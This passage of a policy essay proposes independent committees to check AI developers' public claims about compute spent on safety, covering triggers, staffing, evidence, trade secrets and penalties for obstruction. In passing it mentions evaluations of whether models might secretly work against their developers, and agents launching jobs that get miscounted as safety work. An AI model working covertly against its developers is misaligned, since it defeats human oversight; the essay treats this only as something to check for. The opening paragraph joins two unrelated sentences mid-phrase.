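Researchers are working on technical ways to verify what AI chips have done. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a meeting in May at which more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to a developer's models. One approach is recomputation, which means rerunning part of a recorded job to see whether it gives the same result. This could show that a job in the log took place, but not why anyone ran it. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (December 2026), a survey by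 David (in Somerville), who claims no expertise, concludes that the technical tools for policing a treaty on AI aren't ready to use.

Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If they mean 6 percent of all compute, that is about 42 million chip-hours in the example. That error would be tolerable when measuring capabilities research, which takes 64 percent of all compute in their illustration, but it would make the method useless for checking a claim about 17.5 million chip-hours of safety work. A committee investigating safety claims would therefore have to look closely at individual projects and talk to the people who ran them.

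### A promise definite enough to break

The committees at Mattel and Gulf investigated breaches of a legal duty to report honestly to investors. AI developers have no settled duty to spend any particular amount on safety, so a committee might seem to have nothing to investigate.

A review committee wouldn't have to decide how much a company ought to spend. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking whether a company follows its own safety policy from checking whether the policy is good enough. The committee could limit itself to the first kind of check and ask whether the company did what it told the public.

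The committee can check a company's commitment only if it is specific. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews of vague commitments can become box-ticking exercises. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent, for instance, had no clear schedule. A checkable commitment would state the number of chip-hours, the period, what counts as safety and what the percentage is a share of. If the company leaves one of these out, the committee should report the result under each reasonable reading, not just the one that suits the company best.

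A company can avoid this scrutiny by promising nothing. A committee can't prevent that, and only a law or a demanding customer could make a reluctant company publish a figure.

A private company also has no regular securities filings for a committee to correct. It could accept the duty in a contract instead. Investors could require this before providing money, and governments before buying the company's services. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends using government purchasing this way to encourage audits. The contract would need to specify who can enforce it, because members of the public usually can't.

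Dean and Larsen would start by putting compute figures in the safety plans that California requires from large developers, and later add them to financial filings, where false statements are more dangerous for the company. A company might make a cautious promise in the legal document and a more generous one elsewhere. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic already has one safety document written for California's law and a separate policy of its own. A committee should therefore be able to examine any public statement about safety resources, including in blog posts and interviews.

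### What would start an investigation

The commitment should list the events that start a review, so that managers under suspicion don't have to agree to one. Four events seem suitable:

1. An outside auditor finds that the company's records differ from its published safety compute by more than 10 percent, and the company can't explain the difference within 30 days.
2. Three current or former employees with direct knowledge tell a designated outside lawyer that a published figure is false.
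3. The company misses a scheduled disclosure, or changes its definition of safety without recalculating its earlier figures.
4. An auditor resigns or reports that the company has refused access to relevant records.

The second event would have applied to OpenAI in 2024, when about six people told a reporter about the missing compute. The lawyer should interview the employees separately before starting a review, since three people can repeat the same rumor. The company would also have to promise not to punish them or take back their shares.

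These thresholds are judgments, and a company could reasonably choose others. A lower threshold would catch more misreporting but trigger more investigations over honest mistakes.

### Who would investigate

The company's independent directors could choose one member, and an outside body such as a regulator could choose another. Those two would choose a third to chair the committee. No member should have worked for the company, overseen its safety controls or audited its compute figures. This rule would exclude members of the board committees in the White House accord, who might otherwise have to investigate their own mistakes.

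A committee would also need staff with several kinds of expertise. Homewood and colleagues compare six types of reviewer and find that none is strong in everything. The four largest accounting firms know how to conduct reviews and protect secrets, but have little knowledge of frontier AI. Specialists such as METR know the technology well, but in May 2025 had no experience of checking whether a company followed its own policies. Law firms are good at interviewing people but usually lack technical knowledge. The best option is probably to combine an accounting firm with AI specialists, although the committee would have to make clear who was responsible for each conclusion.

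The committee may not find enough qualified people. Brundage and colleagues consider the shortage of auditors one of the main obstacles to their own plan. But much of a compute investigation is ordinary accounting, such as comparing invoices with a list of chips, and the committee would need AI experts mainly to classify jobs. If two experts each spent half a day on every one of the 400 sampled chip-hours, the work would take 400 working days, or eight weeks for a team of ten. It would take less time if several sampled hours came from the same job.

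Some of the best-qualified people will have conflicts of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that AI companies should not own or govern the organizations that evaluate them, or do other significant business with them. It also rules out payment that depends on the findings. A review committee should meet the same conditions. Even a fixed fee can make an investigator hope for more work, so the company could pay the full budget into a separate account at the start and then not hire the same investigators for anything else for two years.

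### What the committee would have to find out

The mandate should require an answer to each of these questions, even when the answer is that the committee found nothing wrong:

1. How much compute did the company own, rent or receive from partners in each quarter, and how much did it use?
2. How much went to customers, capabilities research and safety research?
3. How much of the safety compute had no product purpose, and how much served both purposes?
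4. Did safety teams ask for compute and not get it, and who refused them?
5. What did senior managers know when the company published its figures?
6. Which business units, data centers and partners did the committee not examine?

The answers should cover each quarter because the timing of safety work matters as well as the amount, and an annual total could hide that most of the safety compute arrived in December. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Taking compute from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time, but taking it from customers does not. When Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, reduces the chance to 51 percent. These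 percentages depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but Gan's general point about timing is plausible because research finished after a dangerous model appears can't help anyone prepare for it.

The committee should also be able to widen its own mandate. If it discovers that the company's managers rented chips through a subsidiary, it shouldn't need their permission to investigate.

### Records, interviews and trade secrets

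No single kind of evidence would be enough:

| Evidence | What it can help to establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Job logs | Who ran each job, when, on which chips and with what code and data | Jobs that nobody logged or that someone described falsely |
| Chip invoices and cloud bills | How much compute the company bought or rented | Compute that a partner supplied without a bill |
| Power records | Whether the number of logged hours is plausible | What the chips were doing |
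| Budget requests and messages | What safety teams asked for and what managers decided | Decisions made in conversation |
| Staff interviews | Why managers made those decisions and what a project was really for | Anything employees are afraid to say |

The company would have to start keeping most of these records before anyone suspected a problem. Dean and Larsen's proposed log includes the owner of each research job, the type of chip, and the code and data used. Because AI agents now start many jobs, the log also records which agent started a job and which further jobs it launched. Without this, an agent working for a safety team could start a large product experiment and the company could count the whole experiment as safety. Barwick had to preserve its records for five years, and the same period would be sensible here.

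Interviews might provide the best evidence of purpose, but employees may hold back. Homewood and colleagues give several reasons, including fear of retaliation, confidentiality agreements and the money they stand to make if the company does well. But staff sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they have not reported to their managers. Reuters reported that METR has asked AI developers to allow private interviews with staff. A review committee should have the right to hold such interviews and to publish what several employees independently told it without the company's confirmation, though it should still give the company a chance to reply.

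AI developers will object that such an investigation would expose their trade secrets. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic considers information about its compute and training too commercially sensitive to publish in full. A person familiar with past negotiations with AI companies told Reuters that disputes arise because the same information may be both valuable property and important evidence of risk.

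This justifies limiting who sees the evidence, but it is a weak reason to refuse an investigation. The committee's staff could read the most sensitive files in the company's offices, on computers that record what they open. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material to only a few members of an audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Some risk would remain. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by outside parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. But most questions about compute don't require access to the model, which is the most valuable thing a thief could take.

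### A public report and a confidential one

The committee would write two versions of its report. The confidential version would go to the independent directors and to a regulator or another outside body named in the commitment. It would contain the exact number of chip-hours, the chips' location, the project names and the evidence about each manager.

The public report would contain the percentages, the error ranges, the definitions, a description of each type of project and the answers to all six questions. It would also quote the company's original claim next to the committee's result. In the example, readers would learn that the company had claimed 20 percent, while the committee found 17 or 18 percent of research compute under the broad definition and only about 5 percent with no product purpose. A competitor could learn very little from this about building a better model. Anthropic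 has already voluntarily published a figure of this kind.

The company could ask the committee to remove details, but the committee would decide. In the public version, the committee should give the reason for each redaction and say whether the missing details affect a conclusion, as METR has done in its reviews. The committee could delay publishing descriptions of unreleased projects for six months, since by then the descriptions would probably have lost most of their commercial value.

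AI progress may make even a quick investigation seem slow. Supermicro's first review took more than three months, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems. This is a serious problem for judgments about whether a model is safe. It is less serious for statements about the past, because if a company used 17.5 million chip-hours for safety in 2026, that will still be true in 2028.

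Delay could still do harm if investors or lawmakers relied on a false figure in the meantime. The committee could report on total compute, the easiest part to check, after 30 days and on everything else after 120. Until then, the company would have to add a notice to the disputed figure wherever it appeared. Barwick's committee had a similar deadline and missed it by many months, so the design also needs consequences for lateness.

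### If the company obstructs the committee

The remedies could become more severe in stages:

1. If the company withholds a record for more than ten days, the committee announces this publicly and describes what is missing.
2. Any chip-hours that the company can't document by the deadline don't count as safety. If it had records for only 50 of the 70 million hours, its share of research compute would fall from 20 to about 14 percent.
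3. If the company still refuses, dismisses a member or changes the mandate, a standby reviewer takes over with the same rights of access. This person would have a contract from the start, like the standby monitor at Hollinger, but would come from a different firm than the committee's advisers.
4. If the committee finds that safety work received less compute than promised, the company has to supply the missing hours within two quarters. If 12 percent of the 70 million hours were mislabelled, it would owe 8.4 million.
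5. If the company doesn't comply, the regulator or the other party to the contract can ask a court to order it to.

The first three stages would not require a busy agency to act. The second is probably the most useful, because it removes the benefit of losing records. The fourth should include some extra compute to make up for the delay, since safety research that arrives a year late may be worth less.

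Obstruction is easier to define than poor work. Hollinger's automatic triggers did not cover a superficial report, and no simple test would catch one. Three outside experts could each grade the confidential version, as lawyers and scholars in Japan do with published reports. If two failed it, the standby reviewer would have to complete the missing parts. Unlike the Japanese graders, these experts would see the evidence, but the arrangement would require three more people with the right skills and no conflicts of interest.

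A court would also have to accept these arrangements. A company that agreed to them voluntarily might later argue that the penalties were excessive or that its directors could not give away so much control. Hollinger's controlling shareholder made a similar objection and lost, but that case involved a settlement with the SEC. Legislation would make the remedies harder to challenge.

### Standing audits and evaluators inside the company

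Regular audits might make such a committee unnecessary. Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors check the safety and security claims of leading AI developers, with access to non-public information, including how the developers divide their compute. They define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this in practice.

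Unlike a review committee, an audit of this kind doesn't need a scandal to start it. Auditors who return every year also learn how the company works, and they could correct a bad definition before it misled anyone. For routine checks of compute figures, a standing audit is the better choice.

The lower levels of assurance rely more on what the company tells the auditors, which makes them a weak defense against managers who lie. An auditor who has approved the figures for three years may also be reluctant to find that they were wrong all along. A committee would have no better technology for finding hidden chips, but it could examine messages, budget requests and the auditor's own work.

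A second alternative is to put evaluators inside the company permanently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed that every leading AI developer give outside evaluators continuing access similar to that of employees. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that they can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, along with testing and auditing.

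Embedded evaluators could see a job log as employees create it, which would make the records much harder to rewrite later. They might also hear a safety team complain about missing compute the same week it went missing. Anthropic plans to have its evaluators monitor the measurements it published in September, including how it divides its compute. If they do this well and can publish what they find, a review committee would add little at Anthropic except in a serious dispute.

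The evaluators' main weakness is that companies choose them and can probably end the arrangement. Mowshowitz attributes the limits on evaluators' access partly to cost and to the companies' wish to protect their intellectual property. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Apollo proposes that evaluators test a developer's specific claims and report publicly on each. Apollo designed this method for claims about whether models might secretly work against their developers, but the method would suit a claim about compute equally well.

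The three arrangements could work together. Auditors would check the published figures every quarter, embedded evaluators would check the logs against what they saw, and a committee would take over if the company could not explain a discrepancy or removed the people who had found it. The committee need not be very expensive. At $3,000 a day, the 400 days of expert work on the sample would cost $1.2 million, and lawyers and accountants might bring the total to several times that. Keeping good logs would probably cost more than the committee over time, but the company would need them for the audits anyway.
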